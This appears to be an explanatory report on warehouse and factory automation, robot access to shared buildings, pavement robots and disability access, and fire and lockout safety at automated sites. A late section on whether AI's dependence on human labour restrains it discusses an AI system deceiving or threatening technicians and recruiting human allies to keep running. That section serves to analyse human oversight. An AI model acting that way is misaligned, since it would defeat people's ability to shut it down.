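Amazon's large robot model, DeepFleet, learns from records of how robots have moved through warehouses and predicts where each will go next, so that the control software can send vehicles around a jam before it forms. In Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, the company says it has billions of hours of navigation data for training. That's plausible, since a million robots working around the clock for a year would produce nearly 9 billion hours.

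Amazon expected DeepFleet to make its robots' travel 10% more efficient. The effect on a whole warehouse is probably smaller. If a robot spends 60% of each trip driving and the rest waiting at stations, cutting the driving time by 10% shortens the trip by 6%. Amazon can make this improvement with software alone, without changing the building. However, DeepFleet only helps the robots work better in buildings designed for them, and doesn't help them work anywhere else.

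AI that recognises and grips objects changes more. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of research, describes RFM-1, a model trained on millions of real picks that helps arms in working production cells handle objects that are new to them. Ocado's arms also have to handle varied objects, from tins to bags of salad. In these systems the bin still always stops in the same place, so the AI only has to deal with the variety inside it. Such a system is probably easier to make reliable than a humanoid that has to cope with a varied room as well as varied objects.

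Robots still can't pick some items. Amazon's Vulcan, a picking robot with a sense of touch, hands over to a person when it can't handle something. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. The remaining gap matters more for large orders. If robots could pick 98% of groceries, and the difficult items were spread randomly across orders, about 60% of 45-item orders would still contain something that a person had to pick. A grocery warehouse would need robots that can pick nearly everything before it could run without people.

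The cost of changing products is the main weakness of lights-out factories, and AI could also reduce it. Nvidia's *Amazon Devices & Services Achieves Major Step Toward Zero-Touch Manufacturing* reports that robots in one of Amazon's device factories learn to recognise new products from simulated images of the devices and workstations, before anyone has built a physical prototype. Nvidia supplies the simulation software, so it has an interest in the result. If the method works as well for assembly as for recognising products, a factory could switch products without weeks of reprogramming, although it may still need new grippers and fixtures.

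Customers already seem willing to pay for adaptable control software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that Skild AI, which sells a general model for many kinds of robot, had more than 60 paying customers ten months after its first commercial deployment. Only 10% of its revenue came from helping robots move around, and most of the rest came from handling objects. This suggests buyers currently value better arms and hands more than better legs, though one company's sales are limited evidence.

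Specialised machines can also leave their closed areas if they perceive people well enough. Amazon's pod-carrying vehicles drive where workers normally don't walk, but its Proteus robot can move among workers. In June 2026 Amazon showed a version of Proteus that accepts instructions in ordinary language. Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) says it roams freely and Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) says the robot is part of a €10 billion investment in Amazon's European warehouses and delivery network.

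## Adapting shared buildings for robots, and who can still enter

Amazon can close its storage areas to people, but the owner of an office tower, hotel or block of flats has to keep the corridors open to tenants and visitors, so robots there share doors, lifts and floors with them. The robot may also belong to one company, the lift to another and the pavement outside to the city, so several owners have to agree before the robot can make a delivery.

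### From the street to an upper floor

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to deliver lunch from a restaurant to the tenth floor of an office tower. Robots like this usually have no arms, so they can't press a button or turn a handle. At most points along the route, there are three ways to get the robot through.

| Point on the route | Use the human control | Send a digital request | Rebuild the passage |
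|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb and crossing | Watch for the pedestrian signal by camera | Ask the traffic signal when to cross | Add a kerb ramp |
| Entrance | Trigger the door's motion sensor | Ask the door to open | Fit a wide automatic door |
| Security door | Hold a badge to the reader | Ask for entry and have the alarm switched off | Put a parcel room outside the secure area |
| Lift | Press the buttons, or copy their signal | Ask for a car and a floor | Add a lift for robots |
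| Corridor | Steer around people | Reserve a narrow stretch | Widen it |

Wheeled robots need ramps to get up kerbs, where a digital request doesn't help. Cities have already built most of the ramps they need, for wheelchair users.

A person can hold up a badge and walk through a security door, but a robot needs more communication with the door system. A booklet from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) describes a standard sequence. The robot drives to a waiting position, registers to use the door, has the door's alarm switched off and sends a request to open it. After the robot has passed, the system checks that the door has closed, turns the alarm back on and cancels the registration. Without these checks, a robot that broke down in the doorway could leave an office open all night.

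The lift is the most expensive part to rebuild, because an extra shaft takes up space on every floor. Connecting a robot to an existing lift can also be slow. AIM Technologies (2025), which sells lift adapters, says that Japanese lifts usually have no socket for outside equipment, so linking a robot to the control panel takes months. Its own adapter connects to the buttons inside the car, sends the same electrical signal as a finger pressing them, and takes half a day to install. However, the adapter calls the lift by selecting the floor where the robot is waiting from inside the car, so the robot may board a lift going the wrong way.

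A full digital link avoids this problem. In the system Mitsubishi Electric (2026) describes, the robot sends a request to a building platform, which calls the lift and selects the destination. The platform then signals to the robot which car to take and when to get on and off.

A humanoid could press the buttons and avoid much of this work. To pass the security door, it would still need permission, which requires some connection to the building or at least a badge.

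### Japan's robot-friendly buildings

METI began a programme for "robot-friendly" environments in 2019. Itabashi (2024), an official in its robotics policy office, explains that Japanese engineers are good at fitting robots to individual sites, but each installation suits only one customer, so prices stay high and few firms buy. METI therefore asks the robots' users to change their buildings and procedures too. The programme also covers food factories, shops and warehouses. For food factories, METI has discussed with retailers whether they could relax their requirements for how a boxed lunch looks, so that a cheap robot arm could pack it.

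Companies working on the buildings part of the programme set up the Robot Friendly Asset Promotion Association (RFA) in 2022. By June 2023 it had 38 full members, including lift makers, property developers, security firms and Toyota. According to the RFA's slides (2023), it aims to let any maker's robot work with any maker's equipment, keep the standards usable in existing buildings, and avoid excessive safety demands that would raise the price.

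The RFA has published five voluntary standards. One defines the messages between robots and lifts, and another defines those between robots and security doors. In the lift standard, the robot sends commands and acts on the lift's replies.

A third standard grades the physical surroundings for wheeled robots. Almost any robot can use a level A route, and most can use a level B route without building work. A level C route needs alterations, a change in how people use the space, or a more capable robot.

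| Feature | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Up to 1 in 12 | – | Steeper than 1 in 12 |
| Step | Up to 6 mm | – | Over 6 mm |
| Groove in the floor | Under 10 mm wide | 10 to 20 mm wide, or up to 5 mm deep | At least 20 mm wide and over 5 mm deep |
| Corridor width | At least 1.8 m | 1.2 to 1.8 m | Under 1.2 m |

The slope and corridor figures come from Japan's accessibility law. The RFA considers 1.2 metres wide enough for a robot and a person to pass each other, and 1.8 metres wide enough for two robots. American rules set the same limit on slopes but allow corridors as narrow as 0.915 metres, which would be level C. A building in the United States can therefore be fully accessible to a wheelchair user but still difficult for a robot, mainly because the robot has to get past people.

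The grades are only a rough guide. The developer Mori Trust (2024) tested them in a 37-storey tower in Sendai with offices, shops and a hotel. Robots had no trouble in places graded A or B, but they also managed some graded C.

Another standard covers buildings with several robots. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can block each other until a person moves one. Under the standard, a robot requests access to the narrow stretch from a server, waits if another robot has it, and releases it on leaving. Railways have long used a similar rule for single-track lines.

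The fifth standard defines a printed marker that robots from different makers can read. It helps a robot work out where it is, and it can warn of stairs or mark an area as closed. The owner needs only one set of markers on the walls, rather than a different set for each maker. Researchers also put a marker on an ordinary folding sign, so that cleaners could close an area to people and robots at the same time. A marker 24 cm wide could define a closed area 2.4 metres across, with a position error of about 8 cm.

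### What it costs and how far it has spread

Adoption is still modest. Octa Robotics, which connects robots to buildings under the RFA standards, reports in the Japan Robot Association's *RFA規格に基づくロボット・建物設備連携と標準化の推進* (2025) that it had equipped 40 buildings by January 2025 and linked robots from 29 companies. It adds that altering a lift's control panel remains expensive and slow. Some robots passed their tests beforehand but failed on site, so Octa and a Japanese certification body have designed a common test.

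The Sendai tower needed no structural work. Over one year, the project connected three groups of lifts and five automatic doors. Two cleaning robots then saved about three hours of labour a day on seven floors. After deducting the cost of the robots, the expected gain was only 320,000 yen a year (about $2,100 at 150 yen to the dollar).

Mori Trust estimated that cleaning and delivery robots for the whole tower would pay for themselves in 4.6 years if the hotel and offices shared three, but in 8.6 years if each part of the building ran its own, for a total of six. Sharing worked partly because cleaners needed the robots at different hours. It also required the hotel and office managers to run one service together, and fire doors between their areas blocked the indoor route. The RFA likewise concludes in its slides that altering a building for a single robot service doesn't pay.

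In blocks of flats, robots could instead save couriers time. Nippon Steel Kowa Real Estate (2024), a developer, timed a courier in a Tokyo tower with about 50 floors and 1,000 flats. The round took 255 minutes, including 87 spent waiting for lifts and riding in them. The developer estimated that the round would take 117 minutes if the courier handed the parcels to robots on the ground floor. That estimate is based on one courier on one day, and it counts only the courier's time. The robots would still have to wait for the lifts, along with the residents.

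The developer also estimates that greater Tokyo's towers, with about 280,000 flats, receive over 20 million parcels a year, and that delivery within a building costs 100 to 180 yen a parcel. At those rates, a tower with 1,000 flats would receive about 71,000 parcels a year, and such a service might earn 7 to 13 million yen ($48,000 to $86,000) from delivering them. That income has to cover the robots, the people who load them and the lift link. The developer worried that a single building might not cover its costs, and recommended starting with new blocks because existing ones need some alterations.

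The best results come from places with steady demand. AIM Technologies says a Kyoto hotel has used its adapter since October 2022, and that robots there make 40 to 50 deliveries a day, which three members of staff used to handle. The company reports no lift faults in the first two years, though it is describing its own product.

### Sharing a lift with a robot

Lift passengers may not know whether to board before a robot, after it or not at all. Many robots can't announce what they are about to do, but lifts often already have a speaker. In *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators*, two Mitsubishi Electric researchers, Adachi and Kakio (2025), tested whether the lift could make these announcements instead.

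A lift in an Okinawa hotel was fitted with a speaker and two lights beside it. When a delivery robot about a metre tall arrived, a voice from the speaker said the robot would take the next lift and asked the passenger to board first. Once the passenger was inside, the voice said the robot was boarding and asked anyone still in the hall to stay out. The lights turned from blue to green to red at the same stages.

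Thirty-one adults (average age 41) each made the journey four times: with the voice, with the lights, with both and with neither. The researchers varied the order. After each ride, participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe the lift and the robot seemed, and estimated how long they had waited.

The voice improved all six ratings and made the wait feel shorter. The lights had no clear effect on the ratings and made the wait feel longer, perhaps because passengers couldn't see them from inside the car. Some participants never noticed them.

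The participants then saw pictures of the lift with a robot inside and rated how much they would hesitate to board. They reported less hesitation with green or blue lights than with red lights or none. But the study reports no significant difference between red and no light, so the evidence that a red light would keep people out is weak.

The experiment had only one passenger in the lift at a time, on one floor, and included no children. The paper doesn't report whether any participant had a disability, which matters because deaf passengers can't hear the voice and blind passengers can't see the lights. A lift probably needs both signals, even though the lights did little for the average participant.

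Robots also slow the lift down. Its doors took an average of 42.5 seconds to close after opening. If the robots in the Kyoto hotel took that long to board each way, 50 deliveries a day would hold the doors open for about 71 minutes. The delay would matter most to people who can't use the stairs.

### Singapore's standards and building assessments

According to Singapore Standards' *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (2025), Singapore's national standard covers the messages between robots, lifts and automatic doors, and what they should do in a fire or a power cut. A*STAR's *Singapore Champions Robotics Adoption And Talent Development With New Open-source Initiatives* (2025) says that work is under way to turn it into an ISO standard. That could spare makers from supporting different sets of messages for Tokyo and Singapore. A*STAR also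 reports that Changi General Hospital has over 80 robots. Software there gives urgent jobs priority, so a robot moving a sick patient goes ahead of one carrying linen.

Researchers in Singapore have also tried to measure how well a building suits robots. *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* (Ng, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method that engineers use to find weaknesses in machines. Engineers normally list everything that could go wrong and score each failure by how serious it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice, then fix those with the highest combined scores first. Applied to a building, the method could show that a glass wall deserves attention before a rough carpet.

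Designers can also use simulation to check a design before construction. In *Designing Environments That Are Robot-Inclusive* (2024), the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested four cleaning robots in six virtual settings that met guidelines for disabled access. One robot reached more of its goals than the other three. Designing for wheelchairs therefore doesn't guarantee that every robot can do its job.

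The software company Beyondsoft worked with the university to assess its own Beijing office. Beyondsoft's *Operationalizing the Robot-Friendly Building Standard* reports that wheels slipped on thick carpet and on edges higher than 6 mm, and that laser sensors registered glass walls as open space. It recommends ramps with a slope below 5 degrees and frosted strips on the glass, which are both cheap compared with a new lift shaft.

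### When changes for robots help disabled people

A level floor helps a wheelchair user as much as a robot, and a robot that carries shopping upstairs can help someone who can't carry it. Lift makers could also let people use the digital links they offer robots. Adachi and Kakio cite an idea from the lift maker KONE for connecting a wheelchair directly to a lift, which could let someone who can't reach the buttons call the lift.

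But the needs of robots and disabled people differ slightly, and the differences matter. A ramp built to Beyondsoft's 5-degree limit would be slightly steeper than 1 in 12, the maximum under the American rule for wheelchairs. The frosted strips sit 15 to 25 cm above the floor, where a laser can detect them but a person with poor sight may not. An automatic door that opens only when a robot sends a digital request doesn't help a disabled person waiting to get through.

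The rules for people are also legally stricter than those for robots. Singapore's accessibility code is binding on buildings whose first plans reach the BCA, the country's building authority, on or after 1 November 2025. Older buildings can stay as they are for now. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 goes further by requiring businesses open to the public to remove barriers from existing buildings where this is "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense. An owner who has just paid to level a floor for robots might find it harder to argue that levelling another for customers costs too much.

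Even in a step-free building, controls that work only through an app can shut out anyone without a smartphone, with a flat battery, or with a disability that the app's designers overlooked. A trial in a Fukuoka block of flats avoided part of this problem. DECN's *Mitsubishi Electric Building Solutions Tests Elevator–Robot Integration in Fukuoka Apartments* (2025) reports that the 50 participating residents could order the robot by phone or on a tablet in the entrance hall. The safest arrangement is probably to add digital requests and keep the buttons. AIM's adapter does this by design, since people can still use the lift if the adapter loses power.

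### Robots on the pavement

Pavements have no building manager to decide when robots may use them. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, mentions a delivery robot that blocked a kerb ramp and stopped a wheelchair user from getting off the road and out of the traffic. A pedestrian who can step over a kerb might not notice such an obstruction.

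In September 2025 a delivery robot collided with a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California. The scooter's rider, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed the encounter. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the robot repeatedly swerved into his path and then braked suddenly. The robot's owner, Serve Robotics, said the robot had stopped after trying to give way, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot when the situation is unclear, but a stopped robot is an obstacle. If a robot 2 feet (600 mm) wide stops in the middle of a 5-foot pavement, it leaves 18 inches (460 mm) on each side, far too little for a wheelchair.

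Software can also put many robots in the wrong place at once. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several Coco delivery robots blocking a pavement in September. Coco said that a deployment error had made them all change route together as they left their station, and that it cleared them within minutes. Earlier in the year, a Coco robot and a Serve robot each crashed into a bus shelter.

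Chicago lets the two companies operate under a pilot programme, and according to CBS News, their permits require them to report injuries. A record of injuries alone would leave out most blocked ramps, because the usual harm is a delay, a detour or a trip that someone gives up. Disabled residents could lose a good deal of access before the loss appeared in such a record.

Residents have used politics instead. At least 3,600 signed a petition to ban the robots, according to 404 Media. In one ward, 83.7% of those who answered a survey strongly opposed an expansion, and the local alderman refused to allow it. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so the figure probably overstates opposition in the ward. WBEZ reports that the pilot can't continue past May 2027 without the city council's approval.

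Robots could also give cities a reason to repair pavements. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities' interest in raising revenue from the robots and sharing their data. A robot that records every broken slab on its route would help wheelchair users if the city spends that revenue on repairs.

### How streets became places for cars

Streets went through a much larger change of this kind a century ago, which Itabashi cites as an encouraging example for robots. In the early Showa era, which began in 1926, Japanese pedestrians, horse carts and rickshaws shared the road with cars. He writes that separating the roadway from the footway helped cars spread, but he doesn't discuss what pedestrians gave up.

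In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American cities responded to the arrival of cars. At the start of the twentieth century, people crossed streets wherever they liked and children played in them. When cars began to kill pedestrians in large numbers, newspapers and judges mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles (40 km) an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

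Norton argues that the threat of such limits pushed the industry to change what people thought a street was for. Motoring groups promoted the word "jaywalker", which mocked people for walking as they always had, because a "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside. Los Angeles restricted how pedestrians could cross streets in 1925, and its rules became the basis of a model ordinance that other cities copied.

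An older view, which Norton wrote against, is that streets changed because most people wanted cars. The number of passenger cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, and no publicity campaign could have achieved that alone. Newspapers had used "jaywalker" since the first decade of the century, at first partly for people with bad manners on the pavement, so the industry didn't coin the word. Many safety campaigners also supported crossing rules simply because they wanted fewer deaths. These points weaken the popular story that car makers invented jaywalking to take over the streets. They are less of a problem for Norton's own argument that organised groups decided whose behaviour had to change.

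Britain never made jaywalking a general offence, yet cars took over its streets too, because fast traffic keeps people off the road even when they are legally allowed to walk there. This makes it harder to argue that the law was the main cause.

Delivery robots are much slower and lighter than cars, and their owners need permits that a city can withdraw, so the same outcome is far from certain. But the law has begun to accommodate them. A 2020 Pennsylvania law counts delivery robots as pedestrians, although they must give way to human ones. A rule requiring people to keep out of the robots' way would be a warning sign.

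### A right to enter, the ability and a reason

To use a place, a person needs a legal right to enter, the physical ability to get in and a reason to go. Pedestrians in American cities lost the ability to use the roadway safely before they lost the right. Many later lost the reason too, when shops moved to places people could reach only by car. Restoring one of the three doesn't restore the others. In 2023, California stopped police from fining people for crossing safely outside a crosswalk, but its roads are as wide and fast as before.

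| Place | Legal right | Physical ability | Reason to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Residents and people they invite | Varies, and older homes often have steps | Living there, visiting, giving care |
| Public building | Almost anyone during opening hours | Usually protected by accessibility law | Services, shopping, company |
| Workplace | Staff and approved visitors | Protected for staff, but robot areas may be closed | Mostly a job |
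| Machine-only site | A few people the owner approves | Often no aisles or permanent lighting | Mostly inspection and repair |

At home, robots barely affect the right to enter, because residents decide who comes in. They may make a home easier to get into and move around if the family clears the floor or removes a threshold for them. Itabashi mentions that shops already sell furniture designed to let robot vacuum cleaners pass underneath. Robots could have more effect on people's reasons to visit. If a robot brings an elderly woman's meals, her son may visit less often, although he might spend the time he saves sitting with her.

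The law protects the right to enter public buildings and much of the physical access to them, so the main risks are practical ones, such as full lifts, blocked ramps and app-only doors. A shop that delivers everything by robot may also close its counter. Customers who relied on the counter because they can't use the app would still have the right to enter, but they could no longer be served there.

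In workplaces, more than in other shared buildings, access depends on having a reason to enter, usually a job. An employer may fit ramps, wide doors and automatic lifts for its robots, so that many more disabled people could work in the building, just as the employer stops hiring. Using humanoids doesn't prevent this, because even if the aisles and benches still suit human workers, people have no reason to use them when robots do the jobs.

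Machine-only sites restrict all three, and an accessible design can't do much about the other two. Most people lose little by being unable to walk through a storage grid. The loss is greater when such a site replaces a place the public used, as when a row of shops closes because a warehouse outside the city now supplies the same customers. Accessibility law wouldn't cover that loss, because it governs how people get into buildings, not whether they stay open.

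## Inspecting, stopping and taking over automated sites

A site that normally runs without people still needs them when a robot jams, a charger catches fire or the control software sends every vehicle to the wrong place. They may need to see what is happening, reach the machine, stop it, isolate its energy sources so that it can't restart, repair it, and do its work by hand.

| Ability | Humanoids in a human-shaped site | Specialised machines in a machine-shaped site |
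|---|---|---|
| See | Watch from the aisle | Mostly rely on cameras and sensors |
| Reach | Walk up once nearby robots have stopped | Use a service platform, or take the storage apart |
| Stop | Stop each robot, which may fall | Often stop a whole area with one control |
| Isolate energy | Disconnect each robot's battery | Switch off fixed equipment, and disconnect any batteries |
| Repair | Take the robot away and bring in a spare | Repair a simpler machine, but perhaps in an awkward place |
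| Work by hand | Possible if trained staff are available | Usually impossible without aisles and benches |

Humanoids don't have the advantage in every row. They can fall, and their behaviour can be hard to interpret even in full view. Liu and colleagues point out that a humanoid's shape leads people to credit it with intentions and understanding it may not have. A supervisor might therefore wrongly assume that a robot facing her has noticed her.

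### Guarded cells and lockout

Factories have long had to protect people working near powerful robots. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the American workplace safety regulator's technical manual, describes the usual methods. A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot. Where a fence would be in the way, light beams, pressure-sensitive mats or laser scanners can detect a person and stop the robot.

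Programmers sometimes have to stand inside the fence while the power is on. They put the robot in manual mode, which limits its speed to 10 inches (250 mm) a second, and hold a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if a frightened programmer lets go or squeezes harder.

Repairs usually require lockout. The technician shuts the machine down, turns off the switch or valve that controls its energy supply, and locks it in the off position with a padlock that only she can open. She then releases any energy left in springs, capacitors or pressurised cylinders and tries to start the machine to check that it stays off.

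An emergency-stop button can't replace the lockout procedure. Under the American lockout rule, which Iowa State University (2019) reproduces, an energy isolating device must physically block the energy, as a circuit breaker or a valve does. The rule excludes push buttons because they only send a signal to the control circuit.

OSHA's accident examples show that a stopped robot can still be dangerous. In one, a technician cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began sending its normal signal again, and the robot resumed its programmed path and hit him. In another, someone accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot. OSHA also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. A lights-out site removes most routine work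 near robots, but people still have to visit for these riskier tasks.

Mobile robots make lockout harder because they carry their own batteries. Turning off a warehouse's main supply stops the conveyors and chargers, but the robots can keep moving. A humanoid that can use a worker's controls could also switch a machine back on by mistake, as the colleague did, and the padlock protects the technician in both cases.

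### The fires at Andover and Erith

Ocado's warehouse at Andover, in southern England, held two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. The designers didn't intend people to enter them. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traces the fire of 5 February 2019 to an electrical arc at 01:41 while a robot was charging. The fault set light to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*.

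An air-sampling smoke detection system failed to detect the fire, and five months later investigators still didn't know why, according to minutes in Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Notice of Meeting* (2019). A camera recorded the ignition, but nobody responded until an engineer saw the fire at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Staff called the fire service about an hour after ignition.

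Firefighters couldn't reach the source of the fire, deep inside the grid. They tried ordinary hoses, compressed-air foam and a very high-pressure water lance. Ocado believed they had contained the fire on the first day, but it spread that night and part of the roof collapsed, according to the company's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked there over four days, but the building was a total loss. Ocado Group wrote down £111.8 million in its *Final Results*. Fighting the fire cost the public service £132,107, which it had no power to recover, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado Andover fire unprecedented within the UK*.

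Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's later report, *Presentation* (2019), concludes that firefighters could not have saved the building, given the delay and the interrupted sprinklers. The Andover fire shows how little people can do once a fire is established in a place they can't enter. It doesn't prove that a grid is more likely to burn down than an ordinary warehouse, since fires destroy those too.

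The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse, in south-east London, did much less damage. It began on 16 July 2021 when three robots collided on the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff left before the fire crews arrived. Around 100 firefighters worked in "hot and arduous conditions inside the warehouse", according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later.

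The fire damaged less than 1% of the Erith grid. Ocado credits its fire-protection measures, many of which followed a 2019 safety review. After the Andover fire, it had added smoke detectors and heat sensors and removed the robots' plastic lids. These changes may well have helped, but the Erith fire also began in the middle of the day, with hundreds of people in the building. Two fires are too few to show how much the design changes limited the damage and how much a quicker response did.

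The safety-testing company UL has since tried taking a grid apart to reach a fire. DeCrane (2021), who works there, reports that specialists practised on a sample grid before 20 firefighters used their method in a live test. After the sprinklers came on, the firefighters removed hundreds of bins with hand and power tools, reached the point where the fire had started and put it out. A grid manufacturer commissioned the work, and the crew had a planned method and working sprinklers. A crew that had never seen a grid might do much worse.

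### When people can't take over the work

The small fire at Erith still disrupted Ocado's service for months. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the company lost about 300,000 orders and £35 million of revenue over the next seven weeks, even after other warehouses increased their output. The company lost about 43,000 orders a week, when it was averaging 338,000. Robots were filling orders at Erith again within a week, but Ocado didn't expect full capacity until the end of November, partly because it chose to add temporary safety measures.

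To replace a grid with manual work, a company would have to find and train hundreds more people and find a building with aisles. Ocado's rebuilt Andover warehouse has a new grid and a capacity of about 60,000 orders a week. If each order contains 45 items, and a person in an ordinary warehouse picks 120 an hour, as in the earlier example, picking alone would take about 600 full-time workers. At Ocado's 2025 average of 245 items per hour of labour, about 300 people can do all the work in the building.

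Organisations that keep manual equipment and skills can recover faster. In December 2015, attackers used the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies to cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. In 2017, malicious software disabled computers across the shipping company Maersk, including at some of its port terminals. Its chairman later estimated that staff had handled about 80% of the normal volume manually during the ten days it took to rebuild the systems. Most of the cranes still had drivers, so staff were mainly doing by hand the record-keeping and booking that computers normally did.

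Even at a site laid out for people, workers may no longer be able to take over from the machines. If an employer stops hiring and a fifth of its trained workers leave each year, only about a third remain after five years. The benches and aisles would still suit people, but few of the staff would know the work. Suppliers might also have stopped making labels, trolleys or tools for human workers.

### Wide reach and shared faults

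The features that let a humanoid work in a human workplace also let it operate controls its owner never meant it to touch. A faulty shuttle might drop a bin or block a rail, but a sufficiently capable humanoid could also open a valve, close a circuit breaker or turn off the sprinklers. The risk is small with today's humanoids, but it grows as they gain useful skills.

A machine can do serious harm even if it is bolted down and can't reach the control room, for example if it handles molten metal or controls a city's water supply. If people can't enter the site or operate it by hand, their only way to limit the damage may be to shut everything down.

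In a large fleet, one software fault can also affect every robot at once. Suppose a site has 100 robots, each out of action on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more are out on the same day is less than one in ten million. But one faulty software update could disable all 100 and stop the whole site, however reliable each robot is. Keeping a few spare robots doesn't help, because they run the same software.

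In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. Robots can share faults too, including specialised ones. Policy Gradients describes a future factory in which one AI controller coordinates many industrial robots without human involvement, and a mistake in that controller could affect the whole production line. A shared fault in humanoids could spread further because the same model might work in warehouses, shops and homes.

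An intruder who gains control of a shared update system could also affect many sites, and what the robots could do would depend on their bodies and surroundings. Owners can limit the damage by keeping fleets on separate networks and updating a few robots first. But staged updates delay urgent security fixes, and a fault that appears only under rare conditions can go unnoticed in the first few robots.

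### Does AI's dependence on people keep it in check?

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs. People do most of the physical work in the data centres, power stations and chip factories that provide these. If an AI system began to act against human interests, these workers could refuse to maintain it, and it would eventually stop. A company or government that used AI against the public would also need many workers to cooperate, which could restrain it.

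Capable robots weaken this check because fewer people have to cooperate and the system can run for longer without them. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 physical repairs a month and each technician can do 50, so it needs 20 technicians. If robots take over 95% of the repairs, it needs only one. If the centre has enough spare equipment to survive 300 missed repairs, it could run without technicians for about nine days before the robots arrived, and for six months afterwards. It would still depend on a person, but someone who wanted to keep it running would have six months to find, deceive or threaten a single technician.

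Humanoids could weaken the check sooner if they became good enough to work in existing power stations and repair shops. Specialised machines usually need construction work first, which would give regulators more time to notice, but people might be unable to take over the finished sites. Neither kind of robot is close to maintaining the whole supply chain, and people still repair both.

One objection is that AI systems don't need robots if they can get people to work for them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued in a 2022 essay that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats. A technician who replaces a pump usually doesn't know what software the data centre runs, so she may never realise she has a reason to refuse the job.

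Withholding human labour may also work too slowly, or hurt too many people to be used. A system could do great harm in a few hours, long before a missed repair mattered, and workers might hesitate to shut down a power station that also supplies hospitals. These are strong objections to relying on human labour to prevent a sudden disaster, but weaker objections to relying on it to stop a system from running independently for years.

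Supporters of robots can add that robots don't have to be controlled by the AI system people are worried about. A separately controlled robot could help people by entering a burning building or disconnecting equipment in a contaminated one. This is a good reply if the separation is real. If the same model, update system or company controls both the data centre and its repair robots, the robots would probably fail as a safeguard when people needed them.

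### What it costs to keep people able to intervene

The cost of preserving oversight depends on the site, but the rebuilt site from the earlier worked example gives a rough idea. It cost $20 million to build and about $5.04 million a year overall. The spending figures for each measure below are invented.

An independent stop works even if the robots' main software has failed. On fixed machines, it can be a separate circuit that cuts the power. Mobile robots can stop when they lose a continuous radio signal, although a walking robot also needs a way to sit down first. False alarms are the main running cost. The example site costs about $575 an hour whether or not it is producing, so one mistaken hour-long stop a month would waste about $7,000 a year, plus any lost sales.

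Safe entry routes take up space. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide to preparing for fires in storage grids, includes sample plans in which firefighters enter at marked points through light panels that they can remove without special tools. Before removing the columns behind the panels, they have to check that no robot is overhead, because each robot weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg). They may also have to prop up the grid as they tunnel in. One plan leaves 4-foot (1.2-metre) gaps between blocks of bins to slow the spread of fire. A gap every 24 metres would use about 5% of the grid's length. If replacing the lost space raised the cost of the example site by 5%, the increase would be $1 million, or about $102,000 a year.

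These routes matter because sprinklers alone will probably not put out a grid fire completely, the insurer If warns in *Top loading automated storage and retrieval systems* (2025). It advises owners to involve the local fire brigade during design. Owners can also keep the most dangerous goods out of the grid, but they then have to pay for separate storage. The *Position statement summary* (2024) from Fire and Rescue NSW, the fire service for the Australian state of New South Wales, opposes storing flammable goods in these grids at all.

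Local manual controls let people act when the network or control room fails. The planning guide includes water nozzles that staff can aim remotely using infrared cameras or work by hand from a raised walkway. If such controls cost $300,000 at the example site, they would add about $31,000 to annual costs, before testing and repairs. People can also make mistakes with them, as happened with the Andover sprinklers, so staff need to know who may turn off a safety system and when.

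Rehearsals show whether people can take over. At the human-shaped site in the example, 100 people could each practise the work for four eight-hour shifts a year. At $45,000 for a 2,000-hour year, their time would cost $72,000 a year, if the employer could find people willing to work so rarely. Staff at a machine-shaped site can rehearse stopping, entering and restarting it, but they can't practise manual work that the layout makes impossible.

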